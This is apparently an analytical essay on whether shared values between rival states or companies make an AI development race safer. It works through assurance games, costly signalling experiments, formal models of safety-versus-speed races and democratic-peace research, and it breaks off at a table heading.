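Even rivals who want the same outcome can fail to reach it. Jervis starts from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each may worry that another has misunderstood the plan, won't be able to resist a rabbit, or doubts somebody else in the group. Voicing these worries makes things worse, because a hunter who doubts the others looks likely to leave.

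Jervis then gives five factors that make cooperation more likely, the same five that Askell and colleagues later applied to AI developers. Shared values affect two of the payoffs, though Jervis doesn't list them as a separate factor either. Being exploited is less of a disaster if the other side has a compatible ideology. And mutual cooperation brings what Jervis calls a "double payoff" if each side also takes some satisfaction in seeing the other prosper.

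Some numbers show how this works. The table gives A's payoff in an assurance game between two countries developing AI.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. A's expected payoff is 4p if it holds back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it races. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so A needs to be more than two thirds confident that B will hold back.

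Suppose B would be a friendly winner. If A holds back and B races ahead, A lives in a world run by people it broadly agrees with, and gets 1 instead of 0. Holding back is now worth 4p + (1 − p), and the threshold falls to 1/2. If A is 60% confident that B will hold back, it would race against a hostile B but hold back with a friendly one. Shared values can therefore change what rivals near the threshold do, even if they change the payoffs only slightly. Rivals who are 95% or 10% confident in each other will do the same thing either way.

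In general, the threshold is L/(L + G), where L is what a side loses by holding back when the other side races, and G is what it gains by holding back when the other side does too. In the first case, L is 2 and G is 1. If losing to B were no worse for A than a race between them, L would be zero, and A could hold back without any confidence that B would do the same.

A friendlier B also makes mutual racing less bad, because B will sometimes win. If the payoff from mutual racing rises from 2 to 2.5, L is 1.5, G is still 1, and the threshold is 60% instead of 50%. Shared values still help in this example, but they help less, because they make both racing and losing less bad.

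People with the same values can also disagree about L. Jervis describes the American argument over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides could share the same view of Soviet communism and still reach different conclusions, because they disagreed about how vulnerable the country was.

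Vulnerability can also make a difference in values more dangerous. After the Napoleonic Wars, Jervis writes, Austria feared revolutions abroad because they would encourage its own discontented groups, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Britain, a politically stable island, could ignore the same revolutions. The Chinese government's rules against chatbots that encourage people to overthrow the state suggest a fear closer to Austria's. A government with that fear has more to lose from a world that runs on a rival's AI models, even if the rival never threatens it with force.

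### Values that nobody can see

In the assurance game, A responds to what it believes about B. If two governments both want to hold back but each is only 60% sure of the other, and the threshold is two thirds, both will race even if their values are identical. Even if A knows B's values, B may be unsure about A and race out of caution, in which case A should race too.

The political scientist Kydd (2000) models how governments in this position could reassure each other. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy government has the payoffs of the stag hunt, and an untrustworthy one has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each government knows its own type but not the other's.

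To reassure a rival, a government must send a costly signal, which is an action that a trustworthy government would take and an untrustworthy one would not. Announcing good intentions does not help, because an untrustworthy government would make the same announcement. Kydd finds that costly signals exist if trustworthy governments will take greater risks to cooperate, and applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

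Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Pairs of players chose twice whether to cooperate or defect. In the second round, a "benign" player got $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for defecting while the partner cooperated, 33 cents if both defected, and nothing for cooperating while the partner defected. A "hostile" player got 67 cents if both cooperated and $1 for defecting while the partner cooperated, and so always did better in that round by defecting. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a factor that set its stakes. Players knew the chance that their partner was benign, but not which type their partner was.

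Suppose the chance that a partner is benign is one in three and both rounds have equal stakes. A hostile player can pretend to be benign by cooperating in the first round, but this costs 33 cents whatever the partner does. In return, the player gets a one in three chance to cheat a benign partner in the second round for an extra 67 cents. That chance is worth about 22 cents on average, so pretending loses money. For a benign player, cooperating in the first round costs about 11 cents on average, and the chance of finding another benign player is worth 22 cents. So only benign players should cooperate in the first round, and cooperating identifies them as benign.

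This works only within a range of stakes. If the first round is worth half as much as the second, pretending costs a hostile player only 17 cents and becomes worthwhile. If the first round is worth more than twice as much as the second, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. Much of what governments and companies offer in AI probably involves stakes so low that a hostile player would offer it too. Chinese companies' open releases, for example, make commercial sense anyway, so they are weak evidence of the companies' intentions or their government's. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in a country's largest data centres would be a stronger signal, because a government planning to cheat would have much more to lose from it.

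In Kydd's theory, rivals can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first, as long as they choose the right stakes. Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, think that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst. The experiment, whose 321 players were nearly all students at Purdue University, partly supported both views. Costly signals carried more information. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. But when players had only a one in three chance of a benign partner, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

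The players competed for small sums of money and lacked the diplomats, spies and years of experience with each other that real governments have. On the other hand, Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and told players the exact odds. At low trust, most of the benign pairs still ended up in conflict, although their aims were compatible by design.

Misunderstandings make it even harder for rivals to see each other's values. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) distinguishes public misperceptions, which eventually lead to cooperation, from private ones, which can trap both sides in conflict. This makes sense because a government that knows its rival has misread it can make allowances for a hostile reply, while one that doesn't know will take the reply as proof of bad intentions.

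Political systems may affect how much rivals compete, for a reason that has little to do with values. Yoder and Haynes mention that a leader can signal good intentions by committing to them in front of voters who would punish a change of course. A secretive government has no such audience, so it will find its aims harder to prove, even if its rival shares them. Democracies might then trust each other more because each can see more of what the other is doing, and an observer could easily mistake this for an effect of shared values.

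### Do states care who gains more?

So far we have assumed that each side cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states also care about the gap between their payoff and the other side's. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its partner more, because no higher authority protects it if the partner later becomes an enemy. In Grieco's formula, a state's satisfaction is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which the other side's payoff exceeds its own. k measures how sensitive the state is to gaps, and it is larger between enemies than between close allies.

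A modest k turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. When both sides do the same thing there is no gap, so mutual restraint is still worth 4 and mutual racing 2. But a side that races alone gets 3 while the other gets 0, so its satisfaction is 3 + 3k, which is more than 4 once k exceeds 1/3. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. If states cared only about the gap, the contest would be zero-sum.

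Anything that lowers k could reverse the change. Shared values might lower it, but on Grieco's reasoning only if they made future enmity unlikely, and they give little assurance of that. As Jervis says, leaders cannot bind their successors and "values can shift", and a large lead in AI could outlast the government that won it.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in a 1991 reply that Grieco had misidentified the source of the problem. The states in Powell's model care only about their own gains, but they worry about gaps because a state that falls behind may face an attack. They refuse deals that favour the other side when the losses from war would be small enough to make fighting worthwhile, and accept those deals, with the same preferences, when the losses would be too large.

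In Powell's model, states become more cooperative without any change in values, as long as a lead is hard to use as a weapon. If Fearon is right that AGI would not free any state from nuclear retaliation, that is a reason to expect states to worry less about gaps in AI. They would still have some reason to worry, because a country with better AI might hack a rival's banks and power grid at far less risk than invading it. Concern about gaps is also strongest when there are only two contestants, because with more, a state that rejects a good deal with one rival risks falling behind another. Only two countries are building AI at or near the frontier.

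### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026), who teach at the University of Hong Kong, define a race as a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither side can easily keep from the other. They argue that AI models are the reverse. A developer can keep its models from others, as OpenAI does with Chinese users, and many people can use the same model at once, as with DeepSeek's open models. Babic and Wong say some economists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. The "stag" is partly the profit from developing AI for the public's benefit and partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

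The conclusion may be right, but the argument for it is weak. A game is a stag hunt if its payoffs fall in a certain order, and the nature of the good does not determine that order. Two governments could run the same open model and each still gain by being first with a better one. Whether the AI race is a stag hunt depends on whether mutual restraint is worth more than a lead, and Babic and Wong do not try to estimate the value of either.

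They are more convincing when they complain that people who talk about winning ignore what cooperation could bring. Jervis gives the example of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both did, and recommended building. The author did not mention the possibility that neither would build, despite accepting that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. Four years later, parliamentary Britain and tsarist Russia agreed to divide Persia into spheres of influence, without consulting the Persians.

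If AI competition is a stag hunt, rivals don't need shared values to cooperate. They only need to prefer what they can gain together and be confident enough that the others will cooperate too. The summary of *The Middle Powers' Stag Hunt*, a Policy Prompt podcast interview with Babic and Wong, says that "unity is not a prerequisite" for gaining more together.

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, doubts that the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma is usually an adequate model of international conflict, and thinks the general problem is how to enforce agreements when no authority stands above the parties. In the payoff tables for these games, both sides choose once, without seeing what the other does, whereas real governments can often watch and respond. Jervis similarly argues that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what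 the other does instead of guessing. Inspections give it earlier warning of cheating, and breaking a large bargain into small steps limits what it can lose at each one.

For AI, that could mean a one-month pause, followed by another if inspectors confirm that both sides kept to the first. If one side cheated, the other would lose about a month, regardless of what it thought of the cheater's politics. The method would fail if one month could decide the race, which might happen if AI systems could improve themselves very quickly.

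## What do models of an AI race predict when hostility falls?

Several researchers have modelled how careful rivals in an AI race choose to be, using a single number for hostility. In these models, lowering that number reduces the risk of disaster, or at least does not raise it. How far the risk falls depends on how many rivals there are, what they know about each other, and how much speed they gain by cutting corners. In other models, rivals race without any hostility.

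### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

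A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI would be to build.) All n teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

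Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than ε. Turning a rival's victory into its own is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains ε · es/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

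es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

Safety cannot go above 1, so if µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and there is no risk. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). The risk depends on e and n only through their product, so halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams.

If each team knows its own capability x but not anyone else's, it chooses s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, because they have little chance of winning if they are careful.

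If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that careful without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 if e is 1, 0.4 if e is 0.5, and 1 if e is 0.2.

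Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. The table shows it for µ = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| **Only their own** | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| **Everyone's** | 67% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes a race between two teams safer in every row of the table, but how much safer depends on what the teams know. Halving enmity eliminates the risk when neither team knows either team's capability, but reduces it by only a sixth when each team knows its own. Adding competitors can undo the gain. With no information, five fairly friendly teams run a higher risk (60%) than two teams that see each other's victory as a disaster (50%). This matters for AI because dozens of companies are competing, even if only two countries are near the frontier.

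The effect of enmity also depends on µ, which measures how much differences in capability matter compared with cutting corners. With two teams and no information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk only from 95% to 90% if µ is 0.1, because corner-cutting decides the race and even mild rivals do a lot of it. If µ is 2, the same change has no effect, because even bitter enemies take full precautions. Shared values can therefore make a large difference only when µ is between these extremes, and nobody knows what µ is for AI.

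Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". They suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, though only the last of these is about values.

But the teams in this model don't have to become friendlier to benefit from restraint. With two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 and no information, each team in equilibrium wins half the time with a safety level of 0.5, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both agreed to take full precautions and did so, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would double to 0.5, even though each regards the other's victory as being as bad as a disaster. Each would still need some way to check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

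### When the laggard gambles

Teams in the basic model choose once and cannot wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that watch each other's progress and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or learn more about it first. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is therefore the harm from losing as a fraction of the harm from a disaster, and must be between 0 and 1. These payoffs are the basic model's with 1 subtracted from each, so e means the same in both models.

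Each state has knowledge at level 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version that its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

Suppose both states are at level 2. A state that waits has an even chance of winning, so it expects to lose e/2. If it deploys the weaker version now, it ends the race immediately with probability p, which includes a probability d of disaster. Deploying early reduces its expected loss from being beaten by p · e/2 but adds an expected loss of d from disaster, so it is worthwhile only if ep is greater than 2d. If d is 1% and p is 12.5%, for example, both states will wait until one of them has mastered the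 technology as long as e is no higher than 0.16, and the risk is then zero. Very mild rivals can therefore avoid the danger completely without any agreement.

Above that threshold, a state that has fallen behind waits if its hostility is moderate, because its technology is too dangerous for what it could gain. It starts to take risks only if it catches up, so the race is most dangerous when the two states are level. If its hostility is high and its technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard will gamble on that technology before understanding it. The race then becomes safer if the laggard catches up, since it could get the same performance from a technology it understands better. A laggard with almost no chance of winning does not gamble, however hostile it is.

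If this applies to AI, American policies that keep China behind would make the race safer if Chinese leaders could accept an American victory, but more dangerous if they could not and had models good enough to gamble on. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the result to decide whether to help or hinder a particular country, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports that being behind led to risk-taking in the laboratory. That fits the idea of a laggard taking risks out of desperation, but people may also gamble to win a prize, without any hostility.

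Lower enmity never increases the risk in Stafford and colleagues' model, but better safety research can increase it when rivals are friendlier. In one example, enmity (e) is 0.3, and neither state deploys its most powerful version if doing so has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to just under 17%, both states deploy it at every stage of the race, and the overall risk rises. More hostile states would already have been deploying it, so the same research is more likely to lower their overall risk.

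These are best-case figures. The game often has several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, but real governments could end up in a riskier one.

### Luck and secrecy

In the basic model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give luck a part. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, and the first wins with probability

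1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m sets how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows, the race approaches the basic model, in which the higher score always wins.

When m is close to zero, even bitter enemies take full precautions, since cutting corners hardly improves their chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that early research is like this, and point out that American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission when nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. When m is large, a little enmity is enough to make the race dangerous. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, µ = 1 and no luck, the risk is 67% at e = 1, 42% at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0. Halving enmity from its maximum therefore removes only 25 of those 67 percentage points.

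Adding luck also removes an odd result from the basic model. When two teams know only their own capabilities and µ = 1, the risk is 1 − 2/(3(1 + e)), which is still about 33% when enmity, e, is close to zero. Teams that hardly mind losing still give up some safety, because if a strong team slows down, a weaker and less careful one will win. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, when luck also affects who wins, both teams move to full safety as enmity disappears.

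Secrecy can matter as much as hostility. Rivals relax when they learn that they are far apart but race harder when they learn that they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with e at 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if m is above about 6. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had. The Americans wrongly believed they were behind and sped up, which required no change in either side's values. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

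The basic model also counts only the winner's precautions, but a company can cause a disaster while testing a system that loses the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to include this risk. With two teams, µ = 1, no information and no luck, if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, halving enmity from e = 1 to e = 0.5 lowers the risk from 75% to 25%. In the basic model, the same change lowers it from 50% to zero. The risk is higher in the extended model because each team gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less careful.

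They also consider how much each side minds a technological disaster, a difference in values that is separate from hostility. Democracies tend to take more care than autocracies to avoid casualties in war, they write, so democracies may also mind such a disaster more. If so, autocracies cut more corners, and a democracy cuts more corners when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The race is safer when both sides dread a disaster, which they could do while disliking each other.

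### Races without hostility

In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two identical players each decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. It is worth V to the player that deploys it and costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. In the simplest case the winner takes everything, and the payoffs are:

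- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- going second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose π is 0.5, I is 10, D is 100 and V is 60. The player that deploys first expects to lose 30, but the one that goes second expects to lose 50, so both hurry to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. With the other values unchanged, a player prefers going first when V is above 20, but deployment is worth its risks only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,020 and the lower limit stays at 20.

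This result depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Going second means that the rival deploys. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, which is much better than losing 30. So a player that was confident its rival would hold back should hold back too, and the size of the disaster would affect its decision. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. That may be true of AI, but it means the model describes players who have already lost confidence in each other and doesn't show that such confidence was impossible.

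Tan's players do not differ in their values, but friendliness can be added by assuming that each player values a rival's safe success at a share f of its own. Going first is then better only if (1 − f)πV is greater than I. If f is one half, the lower limit of the suicide region doubles from 20 to 40. The region closes only when f reaches 83% if D is 100, or 98% if D is 1,000. Friendliness helps, but players who expect each other to deploy need to be almost indifferent to who wins, especially if the disaster would be very bad.

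Tan also finds that players race harder if each thinks it is more careful than the other. The extra incentive to go first is D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. If D is 100 and a player thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, the extra incentive is 10. That equals the cost of deployment, so the player would want to go first even if AGI were worth nothing. Two players with the same values could each think they are the more careful one, because this is a belief about competence.

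The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) are also identical, and each cares only about its own profits. Each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. In one example, better technology alone makes a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.3, and taking market share adds another 0.5 when the firms are level. If market share did not depend on who was ahead, both firms would stop when the chance of disaster per unit of time reached 0.3. Because market share does depend on who is ahead, they may continue until that chance reaches 0.8.

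In Fudenberg and Koh's model, trust matters more than values. Each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If firms can observe each other only with a delay and trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high trust, two sensible firms almost always stop.

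In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. Getting ahead of that research risks disaster. The firms race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research, out of self-interest, if it is high. In between, either outcome is an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. The game in *Falling Behind* has a similar pattern when players must be either always safe or always unsafe. Both are unsafe if the chance that recklessness leads to ruin is below 51.5%, both are safe if it is above 92.1%, and either outcome is possible in between.

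Fudenberg and Koh's second model also gives a reason to doubt that less rivalry always helps. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. The firms can keep pace with safety research only if this risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a risk of 0.75 is enough for them to hold back. If less rivalry lowers β to 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the firms race even though the risk is still 0.75.

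The firms race because progress by both now makes both much richer, and they prefer the risk to the delay. Their conflict of interest has almost disappeared, yet the world is in more danger. This does not contradict the finding that lower enmity makes a race safer, because β measures lost profit, not enmity. It shows that rivals can both prefer to go too fast. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about everyone else's losses.

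*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the danger each developer imposes on the others, and the contest for the prize. All three can exist even when rivals agree on what a good world looks like.

### What is in the number e?

In both the basic model and the modified versions below, lower enmity makes the race safer or leaves the risk the same, and rivals who agree completely on values may still race for the private prize. The percentages in the table are much less reliable than these two results.

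The biggest problem is that the enmity parameter e combines the ideological stake with the private prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly say that enmity can be high because states are rivals or because the technology would make the winner much stronger. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. Stafford and colleagues give a similar example, and add that e can equally measure how desperate a state is to win. But Britain was also an ally against Germany, so shared values may not explain the difference.

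Suppose e is 1, with 0.6 coming from the private prize and 0.4 from the ideological stake, as in the earlier example about spending. If two teams come to agree completely on values, e falls to 0.6. With µ = 1, the risk falls from 50% to 17% when neither team knows any capabilities, from 67% to 58% when each knows only its own, and from 67% to 48% when both know everyone's. If the private prize accounts for 0.9 of e instead, the risk with no information falls only to 44%.

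Effective enmity can also fall while the teams' feelings towards each other stay the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the basic model a promise that the winner will give part of the prize to good causes. Suppose that enmity (e) is 1, the winner gives away half the prize, and each team considers that half going to good causes 40% as bad as losing it in a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625. With two teams, µ = 1 and no information, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 20%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44 despite the donations.

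The teams' values matter when they choose which causes the donations will fund. If each team thinks the donations would be as bad as a disaster, the clause has no effect on safety. Rivals need at least one cause that both would gladly fund, such as curing diseases. They also need to believe that the winner will pay, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a large lead in AI might be powerful enough to break its promise.

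The basic model gives every team the same e. If only one of two teams becomes friendlier, so that its e is 0.5 while the other's is 1, they choose different levels of safety. With µ = 1 and no information, the hostile team chooses 0.68 and the friendlier one 0.78. The risk is 28%, compared with 50% if both are hostile and zero if both are friendlier. One team becoming friendlier therefore makes even the hostile team more careful, but it reduces the risk by less than half as much as both becoming friendlier would. It also puts the friendlier team at a disadvantage, since that team now wins only 40% of the time.

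Teams in the model also know each other's enmity. Suppose instead that both teams have an enmity of 0.5, but each believes that its rival's is 1 and that the rival has judged it correctly. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.78, and the risk is 22%, whereas it would be zero if they knew each other's true enmity.

The race itself may also increase enmity, since export controls, spying and military uses of AI could each make a rival's victory look more frightening. If enmity (e) rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk for two teams with no information goes from zero to 33%. Rivals who started out on good terms could then lose much of their advantage.

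Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed such a preference. With two teams, the payoffs after a safe victory are 1 for the winner and 1 − e for the loser, which add up to 2 − e. The payoffs after a disaster add up to zero, so the contest is zero-sum when e = 2. With five teams, it is zero-sum when e is only 1.25, because four teams lose each time one wins.

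If hostility is between 1 and 2, two teams with equal chances of winning would still both gain from an agreement, since either might win. But a team that knew it would lose would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, so it would have no reason to keep the race safe. Rivals this hostile could reach an agreement only while each still thought it had a good chance of winning.

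## Do states and people compete less with those who share their values?

In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), the political scientist Alexander Wendt observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. If governments reacted only to each other's weapons, the United States would worry far more about the British arsenal. Wendt argues that the British are friends of the United States and the North Koreans are not, and that friendship and enmity depend on "shared understandings", meaning what each side has learned to expect of the other. Shared understandings are different from shared values, since American and North Korean leaders share the understanding that they are enemies.

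Any of three other factors could explain why the British weapons are less frightening. The two countries are allies with a common interest in deterring Russia, both are democracies, and Americans may see the British as people like themselves.

The American response to China's nuclear weapons helps test whether shared values reduce rivalry. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test in 1964. By 1980 China had many more bombs, but the two governments were jointly monitoring Soviet missile tests from stations in western China. China was still a communist one-party state, and the thaw had begun under Mao, who had also led it in 1964. A common enemy was apparently enough to make Chinese weapons less alarming without shared values. Values might still matter when there is no common enemy, but testing that requires many more cases.

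### Do democracies fight and arm against each other less?

The largest body of evidence concerns the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely if ever go to war with each other. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal studied pairs of states between 1885 and 1992 and recorded whether each pair had a militarised dispute in each year, meaning that one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. When the less democratic state in a pair scored one standard deviation higher on democracy, the risk of a dispute was about a third lower, after allowing for factors such as distance, military power and alliances.

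Pairs of democracies are more peaceful than other pairs of states, and this pattern is very unlikely to be an accident. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that a hidden factor could account for it only if that factor were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. That makes the link between democracy and peace at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. But the calculation doesn't show why democracies are peaceful towards each other, and shared values are only one possible reason.

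If similarity itself makes states more peaceful towards each other, similar autocracies should also be peaceful towards each other. Some evidence supports this. Suzanne Werner found in 2000 that politically similar states had fewer disputes with each other between 1816 and 1985. Mark Peceny and colleagues found in 2002 that no two personal dictatorships, and no two military regimes, had gone to war with each other since 1945. But such pairs are less common than pairs of democracies, and two dictators may have little in common except the wish to stay in power.

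In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), Mark Haas argues that leaders see more threat in states whose ideologies are further from their own. They worry that the rival's ideas will spread to their own citizens, expect conflict sooner or later, and are more likely to misread what the rival does. The 1930s are a useful case because politicians in the same country faced the same foreign armies but disagreed about how threatening they were. French and British conservatives tended to fear the Soviet Union more than socialists did, and were more reluctant to ally with it against Germany.

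Haas's case studies are good evidence that ideology affects perceptions of threat, but weaker evidence about what governments finally do. Churchill had been one of Britain's fiercest anti-communists, but he allied with Stalin as soon as Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. It is also hard to measure ideological distance in a case study without being influenced by knowing the outcome.

There is less evidence about arms races than about war. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) studied the military spending of 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They estimated each country's yearly risk of a deadly dispute, partly from its neighbours' political systems, and tested whether that risk predicted its spending. Each extra percentage point of risk went with about 3% more spending, so a country whose risk fell from 8% to 3% because its neighbours became democracies would spend about 15% less. This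 is an indirect test, because the risk estimate also includes power, distance and trade.

Democracies may also spend less on their armed forces whoever their rivals are, as Benjamin Fordham and Thomas Walker found in 2005. If so, two democracies would tend to have a milder arms race than two autocracies even if sharing a political system had no effect. To isolate the effect of a shared system, you would need to know whether a democracy arms less against another democracy than against an equally powerful and well-armed autocracy.

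### Common values or common interests?

Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in the 1990s that common interests explained the democratic peace. They split the years from 1816 to 1980 into periods and found that pairs of democracies had fewer disputes than other pairs only after the Second World War. Democracies shared political values in every period, but during the Cold War many also shared an enemy. Farber and Gowa used alliances to measure common interests, and argued that changes in alliances explained why the pattern appeared when it did.

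In 1998, Erik Gartzke instead measured how similarly two governments voted in the UN General Assembly. Democracy explained much less of the peace once Gartzke controlled for similar voting. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke attributed the peace to economic development, open financial markets and similar interests.

Defenders of the democratic peace reply that there were few democracies before 1914, so the lack of a clear pattern then is weak evidence that democracy had no effect. Oneal and Russett also argued that a country's political system influences how it votes at the UN. If democracies are more peaceful partly because democracy makes governments want similar things, then removing the effect of similar votes also removes part of the effect of democracy. In the same way, a study of smoking that compared only people with equally damaged lungs would make cigarettes look safer than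 they are. When Allan Dafoe reanalysed *The Capitalist Peace* in 2011 and corrected what he considered mistakes, pairs of democracies again turned out to be more peaceful.

Studies disagree about whether the democratic peace outlasted the Cold War. The democracies lost their common enemy but kept their political systems, so the period afterward should help show which of the two had kept them at peace. Gowa reported in 2011 that the democratic peace had not lasted, and Johann Park reported in 2013 that it had. Serious disputes between democracies are so rare that the answer can depend on which years and disputes researchers count.

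The two sides disagree partly about where interests come from. Western European governments feared the Soviet Union because of its army and because they did not want to live under communism. If they had been indifferent to communism, they would have had less reason to join an American alliance. Farber and Gowa are probably right that common interests explain much of the peace among democracies, but shared values helped create some of those interests. This disagreement matters less for AI than it might seem, because if values reduce conflict by giving governments common interests, a common interest from another source, such as fear of an accident, should also reduce it.

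### Would people attack a fellow democracy?

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks avoided some of these problems with the experiments in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). In 2010 they asked 762 people in Britain and 1,273 in the United States to imagine a country that was close to building its first nuclear bomb and had refused to stop. They told some people, chosen at random, that the country was a democracy and the rest that it was not. The American version also independently varied whether the country was an ally, whether it traded heavily with the United States and how strong its other forces were. So if Americans were gentler towards democracies, it could not be because they assumed democracies were allies.

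| Support for bombing the nuclear sites | Not a democracy | Democracy | Difference |
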